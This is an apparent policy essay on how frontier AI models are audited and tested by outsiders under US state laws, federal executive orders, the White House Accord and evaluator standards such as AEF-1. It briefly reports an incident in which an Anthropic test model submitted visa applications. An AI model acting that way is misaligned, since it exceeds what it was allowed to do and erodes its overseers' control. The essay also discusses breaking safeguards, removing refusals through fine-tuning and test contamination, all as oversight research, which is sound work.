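New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating amendments, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed the amending bill, published by the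 New York State Senate, which repealed and replaced the 2025 text. Much of the new text resembles California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The changes also cut the penalties. The earlier bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeats, whereas Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the new cap as $1 million per violation. However, the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the act and might use it to require more detail about outside testing. California's law leaves such requirements to the legislature.

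### How lawmakers dropped the audit and brought it back

The idea of requiring audits goes back at least to SB 1047, a California bill introduced in 2024 by Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. It would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm, and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Developers would also have had to hire a third-party auditor to check their compliance, under standards set by a new state board. SB 1047 came closer to requiring testing than any of the three laws now in force or about to take effect.

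Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In the parts of his veto message that the committee quotes, he objected to the choice of models but not to audits. He wrote that the bill covered expensive models regardless of how people used them and missed smaller ones that might prove just as dangerous.

Newsom then convened a group of experts, who argued in a June 2025 report for third-party risk assessment. They listed three advantages of outside evaluators: they number in the thousands, have more varied backgrounds than a company's staff, and have no commercial ties to the developer. In July the committee cited the report to justify adding annual audits to SB 53, and compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams.

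The experts' argument doesn't fit the amendment well. Having many different testers helps find flaws in a model, but it is little help when one firm is checking whether a company followed its own protocol. Only the argument from independence applies to an audit, and only if the auditor is independent.

Developers and others had several objections to the bill and to audits in general:

- **Too few auditors.** People who commented on the experts' draft report called the field immature. They also pointed to a lack of evaluation standards and to the trouble evaluators have in getting access to models. The committee replied that audits would not begin until 2030, and that a legal requirement would itself help create a market for auditors.
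- **Secrecy.** The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that making companies justify each redaction protects secrets less well than not requiring the disclosure at all. Wiener's answer was that companies could publish their frameworks in redacted form.
- **Cost.** The same groups warned of significant costs for responsible developers and of $1 million fines for paperwork errors. The bill's main concession was to raise the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which spares smaller companies but does nothing to lower the cost for large ones.

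In their letter, the trade groups were responding to the September version of SB 53, which no longer contained the audit. The committee attributes the removal, along with many other cuts, to "opposition concerns" and doesn't specify which concern was decisive. Anthropic supported the bill and praised it in a letter for applying the experts' principle of "trust but verify" through disclosure. That praise seems generous, since the final law doesn't require any outsider to verify what a company discloses.

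It is harder to establish when New York dropped its audit, but it was probably before the legislature voted. In July 2025 the Californian committee called the audit "arguably the most significant difference" between the RAISE Act and SB 53, but it cited version A of the New York bill, and Hochul signed version B. By September SB 53 had lost its own audit, so an audit in New York would have been an even bigger difference, yet the committee no longer mentioned one. MultiState confirms that earlier drafts of the New York bill had an audit and the final act doesn't. Hochul's complaint about specificity concerned the whole bill, so it doesn't explain why the audit was removed.

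Illinois brought the audit back in 2026 with SB 315. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. At least one other bill before the General Assembly that session also included audits.

The case for independent audits in Illinois was much the same as in California. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which had also sponsored SB 53, said that AI companies "grade their own homework", according to the blog anintent. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification. Illinois gave the auditing market about 18 months from signing, while California had planned to give it more than four years.

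### What the Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of the developer's compliance with section 10 of the act, but does not require the auditor to test any models. News coverage has made the audit sound more like model testing than it is. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* refers to independent inspections of AI systems, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to safety audits of frontier models.

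Section 10 requires the company to follow its framework, which must address ten topics, including risk thresholds, the use of third parties, the security of unreleased models and risks from the company's internal use of its models. The company must also include the required summaries in its transparency reports and send the state summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. The auditor reports on whether the company substantially complied, describes any material departures and the reasons for them, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority.

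A framework might promise that outside experts will spend ten days trying to get each new model to help with a biological weapon. The auditor can ask for the contract, the test records and the minutes of the release decision. If the experts had only four days, the company departed from its framework, and the auditor should report this if it is material. If they had all ten days but were not very good, the company still kept its promise. If the framework never promised such a test, the auditor has little to object to.

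Under the July 2025 draft of SB 53, the auditor would also have judged whether the company's protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about its safety practices. This would have partly addressed the problem of vague promises, and Illinois has no equivalent.

An auditor might end up testing a model under Section 10, which also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company states that its model can't help a novice make a pathogen, the obvious way to check is to test the model. But the act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, and the security measures it allows, such as limits on taking notes or removing materials, suggest that lawmakers had documents in mind. The ban also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so an auditor could review the evidence behind the claim without testing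 the claim itself. An auditor who asked for access to the model would therefore have only a weak argument.

The first auditors may also have little to examine, because the duties to publish a framework and to hire an auditor both begin on 1 January 2028. The audit duty begins 90 days after a company becomes large enough, if that is later. Companies that already have a Californian framework will have a record to show, though the Illinois audit covers compliance with Illinois law. The act doesn't set a deadline for finishing the first audit.

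### Who may be the auditor

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the Illinois General Assembly set two main limits on their relationship. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not let the results determine whether or how much it pays. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. Allowing contractors should ease the shortage of auditors a little, because an accounting firm can bring in the few people who know the subject.

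The act doesn't define "financial interest", but shares would surely count. An ordinary audit fee presumably wouldn't, since the act expressly allows payment. The consultancy in the previous section, which earned 40% of its revenue from one provider, would therefore have a reasonable chance of qualifying in Illinois, although the EU Code's ban on financial dependence should exclude it. The act's rule on shares is clearer than the Code's, at least when the auditor itself holds them. If a member of the audit team holds them, the act may require only that the auditor disclose the conflict in its report.

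Illinois also doesn't limit how many years a developer can use the same auditor or forbid the auditor from selling the developer other services. It doesn't restrict the developer's power to dismiss an auditor partway through an audit either. A developer that dismissed its auditor would still need a completed audit, but it could look for a more lenient auditor.

### Who gets to read the report

The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must list the people involved, the methods, the kind of information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. If these details are not redacted, readers should be able to tell whether the auditor investigated seriously or only spent a week reading policies.

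The developer can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The auditor has no right under the act to object to a redaction or to publish separately, and the developer can impose confidentiality requirements.

Surprisingly, the state also seems to get the redacted version. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency receive a redacted copy and can ask for access to the report, but that access is "subject to the redactions" the developer may make. Another section exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to hold some. Officials might obtain one through a lawsuit. By contrast, SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney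 General request unredacted records, and the EU's AI Office normally gets its Model Reports in full.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties. A company violates the act if it fails to have an audit done or to follow its own framework, so a critical audit could supply evidence for a case. But a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to need an audit. The act sets no penalty for careless auditors, whereas California's July 2025 draft would have fined auditors up to $10,000.

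If Congress passes its own law, a developer may be able to comply with Illinois law by following the federal one, but only if the federal law requires independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois.

### One document for California and Europe

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the safety and security framework that the EU Code requires. OpenAI uses the term "systemic risk" to cover both the Californian and the European concept. The definition includes California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage, and the list of risks includes harmful manipulation, which comes from the EU Code. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

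Some of the commitments are firm. Each covered model undergoes evaluations before release to see whether it has reached a new level of risk. OpenAI will review the framework at least every 12 months and publish material changes within 30 days. Every six months it will decide whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

OpenAI's commitment to involving outsiders is much weaker. It "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", and this "may" include independent evaluators or stress tests of safeguards. OpenAI includes red teaming by human experts in the evidence it considers when judging a model's level of risk, but it doesn't promise in the document to do this for every model.

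California only requires a company to describe its approach to using third parties, and OpenAI's summary probably does that. But the summary poorly describes the EU Code's duty to use outside evaluators, and a reader who relied on it would not learn that OpenAI had accepted such a duty. This doesn't show that OpenAI is breaking the Code, because the document is only a summary and the Code's duties apply whatever it contains.

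METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, offers firmer wording. Its November 2025 version states that the company provides independent external evaluators with access to its most capable model versions, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The template marks which passages come from the EU Code and which from SB 53. METR drew mainly on the Code and doesn't present the template as its view of good practice.

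OpenAI also keeps a separate Preparedness Framework, which describes its approach to severe risks and includes practices that go beyond the law. Those extra promises are probably harder to enforce because they are in a separate document, and SB 53 requires compliance only with the legal framework. If OpenAI gave an Illinois auditor the current Frontier Governance Framework in 2028, the auditor could check whether the promised evaluations took place before release, but could check almost nothing about outside testers, because the framework says only that OpenAI "may" use them.

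## Government bodies as testers in Britain and the United States

The European Commission can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses. The British and US governments test models before release only when companies agree, mainly through the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Taxpayers fund both bodies, so neither risks losing a paying client. But companies could withdraw their access, and both bodies answer to governments that want their own AI industries to succeed.

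### Access by agreement

Britain set up UK AISI, originally called the AI Safety Institute, within its science and technology department in November 2023. The institute tests models for dangerous abilities, tries to break their safeguards and advises ministers. It isn't a regulator and can't delay a release. In the United States, CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It also had "Safety" in its name until June 2025, when the Commerce Department made it the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, with a focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

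The US institute announced its first access agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It would get access to major new models before and after their public release, do joint research with the companies, and work closely with the British institute to suggest safety improvements. In May 2026 the government announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Officials said these partnerships were based on Biden-era agreements they had renegotiated, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that CAISI leads the evaluations, which cover the capabilities and security of early versions of the models.

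A company can refuse to take part, because neither country has a law that makes developers give these institutes their models. It is less clear how easily a company can withdraw once it has signed. The 2024 announcement didn't mention notice periods or penalties. A company that stopped sending models would probably face bad publicity and worse relations with the government, but a court seems very unlikely to order it to resume.

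Suppose a company plans to release a model in three weeks and gives UK AISI a helpful-only version for two of those weeks. The institute finds that the model can plan a serious cyberattack and that a simple trick defeats the safeguards on the public version. It can tell the company and warn ministers, but the company decides whether to fix the problem before release.

The institutes may publish what they find, within limits. In early 2024, UK AISI said it planned to publish a selection of results but withhold commercial secrets and anything sensitive for national security. It also planned to keep details of its methods confidential so that nobody could prepare for the tests. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. When they publish nothing about a model, the public can't tell whether they found nothing, found something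 too sensitive to release, or never tested it. Unlike a private tester, which usually has to protect only the company's secrets, a government tester must also protect the state's.

According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute has sensibly suggested that evaluators should be as open as possible about what they tested and how, and withhold only dangerous details such as weapons-related test questions and working jailbreaks. The public would then at least know that a test had taken place.

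### The reporting duty that lasted fifteen months

For a short time, US companies had to tell the federal government what their red teaming found. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and the US definition of AI red teaming quoted earlier comes from it. The order covered mainly models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold the state laws now use. Developers of these models had to report the results of relevant red teaming and describe what they had done to reduce the risks. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry.

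The order didn't require companies to hire outside testers, and companies that did little testing had few results to report. But they had to report any bad results they found, which the voluntary commitments of July 2023 had not achieved.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so companies no longer had to report to the government. AGORA's *EO 14110* now lists the order as defunct. The testing institute survived because its access had always come from agreements, and the new administration still wanted some testing. The administration's AI plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), gave priority to evaluations and national security assessments, including evaluations of foreign models.

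### Executive Order 14409

The federal government returned to the subject with a new order in June 2026. CGTN (2026) reported that the trigger was Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company had held back from the public because it could expose weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals. The original draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release. Companies wanted 14 days, and the final text allows 30.

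The text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), sets up a process with several steps:

1. Federal agencies build a classified benchmarking process to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations, and set a threshold.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development crosses that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials. A model that does is a "covered frontier model".
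3. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The order describes the framework as voluntary for companies and says its section on frontier models must not be read to authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. The order binds federal agencies, which had 60 days to create the process, but it gives nobody a right to sue if they fail.

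The order is also narrower than the 2023 one. It covers only cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't apply to a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. It doesn't mention red teaming or CAISI, although agencies must consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST. Its 30-day period is about what the EU Code suggests for most evaluations, but the order makes it a maximum. The government's findings go to developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the order doesn't require anything to be published.

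In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) nevertheless describes the result as a "de facto" licensing system. This could be accurate despite the order's wording, because a company that sells to the government, or worries about what the White House might do next, may not feel free to skip a voluntary step. Conner also notes that the administration had still not released the framework more than two months after the deadline for creating it. Outsiders therefore didn't know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters to UK AISI because most of the companies whose models it wants to test are American.

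### An assessor between the company and the NSA

The NSA's director leads the agency that helps set the threshold and also decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy proposal, objects that this leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch mistakes. A classified benchmark makes the problem worse, because university researchers can't rerun it.

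The proposal would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do research for government under long-term agreements. Those agreements restrict their work for others, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. They also have secure facilities and staff with experience of classified work. Government agencies would still take the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. In FedRAMP, however, cloud companies usually hire and pay their own assessors.

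This would be a real but limited improvement. The centres would be independent of the AI companies but not of the Defense Department, which sponsors them and includes the NSA. The Federation counts their existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage. Those relationships do help with speed and security, but an assessor whose main customer is the Defense Department may hesitate to tell the NSA that its threshold is wrong. An extra assessor would also take up part of a window of at most 30 days. The Federation accepts that its proposal requires time and money but argues that the centres' existing contracts and facilities make both manageable.

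The Federation's other proposal is that NIST, after consulting the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, publish criteria for choosing trusted partners based on what an organisation does. The order has no such criteria, so a hospital or software firm can't know why it did or didn't get early access to a powerful model. Published criteria wouldn't make the testing more independent, but they would make favouritism easier to spot.

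### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page document that *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The wording quoted in *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026) commits each company to four layers of control. The company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Independent members of its board must oversee the work and receive reports from the internal and external checkers.

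The pledge on outsiders has two limits. The auditor or evaluator assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If it never built a filter for requests about biological weapons, the outsider has nothing to assess, much as in the Illinois audit. And because the outsider can be an auditor or an evaluator, a company could choose an auditor and never involve a red teamer.

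The pledge on outside assessment doesn't define "independent", set any qualifications or require publication. Wheeler (2026) makes a similar complaint at Brookings in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, arguing that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from a rule requiring accreditation, but she has a point, because companies can apparently use anyone they are willing to call independent.

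Trump calls the accord "morally binding", which in practice means voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) describes it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The document mentions possible future laws or regulations but doesn't create any. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it and called it only "a start". The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead the public, so a company that announced an independent audit and never arranged one might indirectly face legal risk, depending on what it told its customers.

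In early December the companies agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An auditor may therefore start work a month before the company has standards to be checked against. The dates are voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

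The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, now oversees this work. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI, and it has a working group on the accord. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate delays in reporting such incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the leaders is building a system for reporting breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, but that the task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting. If the system becomes mandatory, it will restore a little of the reporting that the 2023 order required, but for incidents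 rather than test results.

### Why use government testers at all

The simplest reason is that a civil servant who writes a harsh report about a company keeps the same salary, so both institutes easily avoid the kind of dependence on the company that the EU Code forbids.

Governments also know things that private testers can't legally know. To judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon would work, a tester needs the correct answer, which is secret. A private red teamer can record that the model sounded confident and used the right vocabulary, but only an official with a security clearance can compare its answer with a real design. Governments also hold secret information about unpublished software flaws and about which groups are trying to get hold of a pathogen. Keeping the tests classified also prevents a company from training its model on the questions.

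A government can also act on the results. If a new model finds flaws in software that hospitals use, officials can help get the flaws fixed before the model is released. Executive Order 14409 creates a clearinghouse for this purpose, where agencies and companies check suspected flaws and decide which to fix first. A university group with the same finding would first have to persuade someone to respond.

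There is some evidence that the companies find this testing useful. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI credits CAISI and UK AISI with concrete improvements to its systems, through work on capabilities and on safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI has reasons to be polite about the governments it deals with, but it also calls for a stronger CAISI, which it could have left out and still been polite.

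Finally, a legislature could make voluntary access mandatory. The company could then no longer end the work, a safeguard that no contract with a private tester is likely to provide. Among other proposals, Congress could consider a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act and OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Khan (2026) notes in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that both appeared in the same week as the executive order.

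### Objections and replies

Politicians can decide what government testers look for. When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, ministers announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That September, the US Commerce Department published CAISI's critical evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the commerce secretary presented it as proof of American dominance. The evaluation may well have been sound, but presenting it this way is awkward for a neutral measurement body.

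The usual reply is that choosing topics is different from changing results, and that publishing methods lets others check the work. This is a good answer for unclassified tests, but for classified ones it is better protection to have a second government test the same model. The British government, for example, has little reason to hide a result that embarrasses a company the US government favours. It therefore matters whether the unpublished US framework allows companies to share their models abroad.

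Governments are also customers. Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to help federal, state and local bodies get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The same government therefore judges how dangerous a model is and arranges to use it. I think this conflict of interest is less serious than it looks for cybersecurity, because an agency that puts an unsafe model in its own network will be among the first harmed. That self-interest does much less to protect people who never use the model, such as those an attacker might target with a pathogen.

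The wish to promote national industry is harder to answer. Trump cancelled a planned signing of the order in May because he disliked the text. Newsday quotes him saying that the US was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. When the Commerce Department renamed CAISI, it also gave the body the task of defending US companies against burdensome regulation abroad. A tester with that second job can still measure a model's abilities honestly, but if it found a serious danger in an American model a week before a Chinese rival's launch, its superiors would have a strong reason to keep the finding quiet. A disaster caused by an American model would hurt the industry more than a delay would, but people under pressure to win a race often discount such risks.

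Voluntary access gives the company leverage over the tester, much as fees do. An institute that publishes a damaging report may worry that it will lose access to the next model. Companies have reasons to keep cooperating, since nobody else can offer them classified feedback and few want to offend a government. But these reasons are strongest when criticism stays private, so they explain continued access better than candid publication. A legal right of access would largely solve this problem, but it would not reduce political pressure and might increase it, because the same officials could then compel a company they disliked to provide access.

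The last objection is that people who can test the most advanced models are scarce, and AI companies pay them far more than governments do. Britain began with £100 million for the taskforce that became its institute, while Congress allowed the US institute up to $10 million in its first budget. Governments could find more staff through the Federation's research centres, or their institutes could help private testers do part of the work.

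### What the institutes advise other testers

The institutes have made a start on this through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links bodies from nine countries and the EU. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and released its first joint guidance, *Best Practice*, at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance is for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests, in which software, often another language model, marks the answers.

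The advice is sound and fairly basic. Evaluators should decide what they are measuring before choosing a benchmark, and check that the questions measure it. They should watch for tests that the best models already ace and questions a model may have seen in training, and compare automatic marks with human judgements on a sample. The guidance also covers elicitation, or getting a model to show its full ability. A tester who uses a prompt that suits a model badly learns little about what it could do with a better one. Repeated adjustment can also produce misleading scores, so the tester should record each change and its effect.

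The document does not cover red teaming, tests of AI agents, studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, or tests of how a model tends to behave. The network chose to cover automated tests because new evaluators are likely to begin with them, which is reasonable for a first document. UK AISI expects later work to pay particular attention to agents. For now, the document offers little help to someone who wants to attack a model's safeguards. It also has no section on independence or on what access a company should provide, so a firm wholly controlled by an AI company could follow every recommendation.

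## Standards and industry guidance for outside testing

The government institutes' guidance doesn't cover independence and access, and formal standards bodies have so far produced little that helps. Evaluators, developers and academics have written their own documents on these subjects. These documents are voluntary, but they could gain some legal weight because the EU Code requires "appropriate" access without settling what that means, and the Illinois act requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, which barely exist for AI.

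*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, November 2024) stated that no standards existed to promote the quality or legitimacy of evaluations of general-purpose models, although the EU had just passed a law that relied on these evaluations. About a year later, a group of evaluators published such a standard.

### AEF-1, the evaluators' standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI models, released *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* on 4 December 2025. The nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to its *Governance* page, and METR staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The standard's 26 authors include Miles Brundage, who led the proposal on frontier AI auditing, and Aidan Homewood, who co-wrote the paper on access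 levels with Charnock, so any agreement among these documents is partly due to their shared authorship.

AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time and doesn't certify organisations. The evaluator fills in a checklist for each report, so readers can see which conditions that evaluation met.

The tester should get "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the minimum as open-ended querying of the model and the ideal as access to its internals. Charnock and colleagues add that the standard recommends sharing relevant background, such as the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model), details of the training data, the company's own test results and known weaknesses. If customers can fine-tune the model, the tester should be able to as well.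 This is sensible because fine-tuning may remove refusals that held up in an ordinary test.

The tester also needs enough computing power to explore and revise its tests, and enough time to be thorough. It must control the evaluation's scope, methods and presentation of results, and be open about its methods. AEF-1 is stronger on scope than the EU Code, whose definition of independence covers an evaluator's conclusions and recommendations but not its choice of questions.

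AEF-1 is weaker than the Code on financial independence. The Code rules out financial dependence, whereas AEF-1 requires that the provider "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Because this wording covers only control that the provider actually exercised, the consultancy that earned 40% of its revenue from one provider could probably meet it if the provider never interfered, though it should fail the Code's test. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, so the former employee who still held shares would presumably have to disclose them but might not have to sell them.

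METR is the clearest adopter of AEF-1, having published checklists with its *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026 and with an assessment of Anthropic that November. The standard depends on evaluators choosing to use it and on companies agreeing to its terms. An evaluator who had poor access can record that on the checklist, which at least helps readers judge how far to rely on the results.

### What the checklist misses

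The most detailed criticism of AEF-1 is Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). He complains that AEF-1 is about 19 pages long but doesn't engage with the large literature on conflicts of interest, and that roughly a third of its 39 references are to its authors' own work. His more serious objections are to specific gaps in AEF-1.

The checklist asks whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the provider or a direct competitor. It doesn't ask about last month's job or next month's. Bak-Coleman gives several real cases:

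- One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.
- A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR is credited in the *Frontier Risk Report*, which evaluated OpenAI, but the report's checklist doesn't show the earlier job.
- Another researcher consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

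None of this shows that anyone softened a finding. The job-talks case comes from METR's own published disclosures, which went further than the checklist required. AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts arguably covers all three cases, but it leaves evaluators to decide what is relevant. That is a weakness because people are poor judges of their own conflicts.

A question about past employment would be easy to add. The journal *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Banning former employees of AI companies from evaluations would do far more harm than asking them to disclose their past work, because many of the people who understand frontier models learned about them at a frontier company.

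AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's stake in it, but prohibits control only by the provider under evaluation. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, which studies the internals of AI models, as one of its outside assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the work. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, so this case may be harmless, but AEF-1 would still require only disclosure if a competitor did control the evaluator. The EU Code has the same weakness. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is stricter and rules out ownership or governance by any frontier company.

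Bak-Coleman also points out that the checklist wouldn't reveal shares held by an evaluator's sister or a donor's undisclosed stake in an AI company, and that AEF-1 can't stop a provider from using future access to pressure evaluators. The objection about access is the hardest to answer, because better disclosure doesn't remove that pressure and a voluntary standard can't create a legal right of access.

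Adan and colleagues also argue that AEF-1 presupposes an evaluator who already has enough access to run an evaluation. They ask who controls the computers, data, funding and model access that testing depends on. They studied twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and three joint exercises by government institutes. In one exercise, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and Britain led the main testing. No document shows Kenya running a model. In the study, groups that designed tests without controlling these resources never had more than partial independence. The sample is small and the classification relies on public documents, but it is plausible that a lack of control over resources limits independence.

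Their scoring is also relevant to the hypothetical nonprofit with 1 million euros of free credits. They count a charitable grant as money the evaluator controls, but a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. AEF-1 has no obvious way to account for that difference unless the provider actually threatens to withdraw them.

### What the developers' association recommends

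The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, published *Third-Party Assessments* on 4 August 2025, four months before AEF-1. The report describes how member companies use outside assessors. A developer's internal team first assesses what a model can do, then whether its safeguards are good enough, and outsiders can contribute at both stages.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) gives three purposes for outside assessment. An outsider can confirm the company's results, add "robust methodological independence", or supply expertise that the company lacks. Only some of this requires a tester who is independent of the company. A company without a nuclear physicist can hire one and benefit from their expertise while directing all their work. Methodological independence means only that the tester uses different methods, so a contractor who depends entirely on the company can provide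 it. A second method is still valuable because it may catch a flaw that the first one missed.

The Frontier Model Forum's account gives the company much more control than AEF-1 does. In that account, developers use outside assessments "where appropriate" and decide on their timing and depth. Under AEF-1, the company is also free not to invite an evaluator. If it does invite one, the work meets the standard only if the evaluator decides what to test, how to test it and how to present the results.

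Suppose a company wants outside testing of a model's ability to find software flaws, and offers a security firm four days with the public version and a fixed list of questions. This could be a reasonable way to confirm an internal result, and the association's summary of its approach doesn't exclude it. Under AEF-1, however, the fixed list would be a problem because the evaluator must control the scope and methods, and four days might be too short.

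The developers have a fair argument for flexibility, since a check on a minor update shouldn't need the same resources as a test of a new and much stronger model. But the company that decides what is appropriate also has a release date to meet. Companies that signed the EU Code have given up some of this discretion, because the Code makes outside evaluation the default before release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that if companies and outside evaluators follow a shared standard, they will spend less time negotiating terms for each evaluation.

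### Three levels of access

Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code recognises three standards that could meet this: "best practice", meaning what providers generally accept as the best techniques; "the state of the art", meaning the forefront of research and technology; and "more innovative" methods that go beyond that. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each. The levels build on the distinction between black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but also cover what the company tells the tester and how much time the tester has.

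| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Model | Black-box, with a helpful-only version, written reasoning and the option to turn filters off | Grey-box, adding word probabilities, filter responses and fine-tuning on the tester's own data | White-box, adding activations, gradients and training towards any objective |
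| Information | Topics left out of the training data, the system prompt, a list of safeguards and brief statements about internal tests | Detailed descriptions of internal test methods and of the model's settings | Full internal reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

To see what difference the levels make, imagine a new model that scores 20% on a private test of laboratory work with dangerous viruses. The company says this shows the model is safe in this area. An outside tester wants to know whether the model scored low because it really lacks the knowledge.

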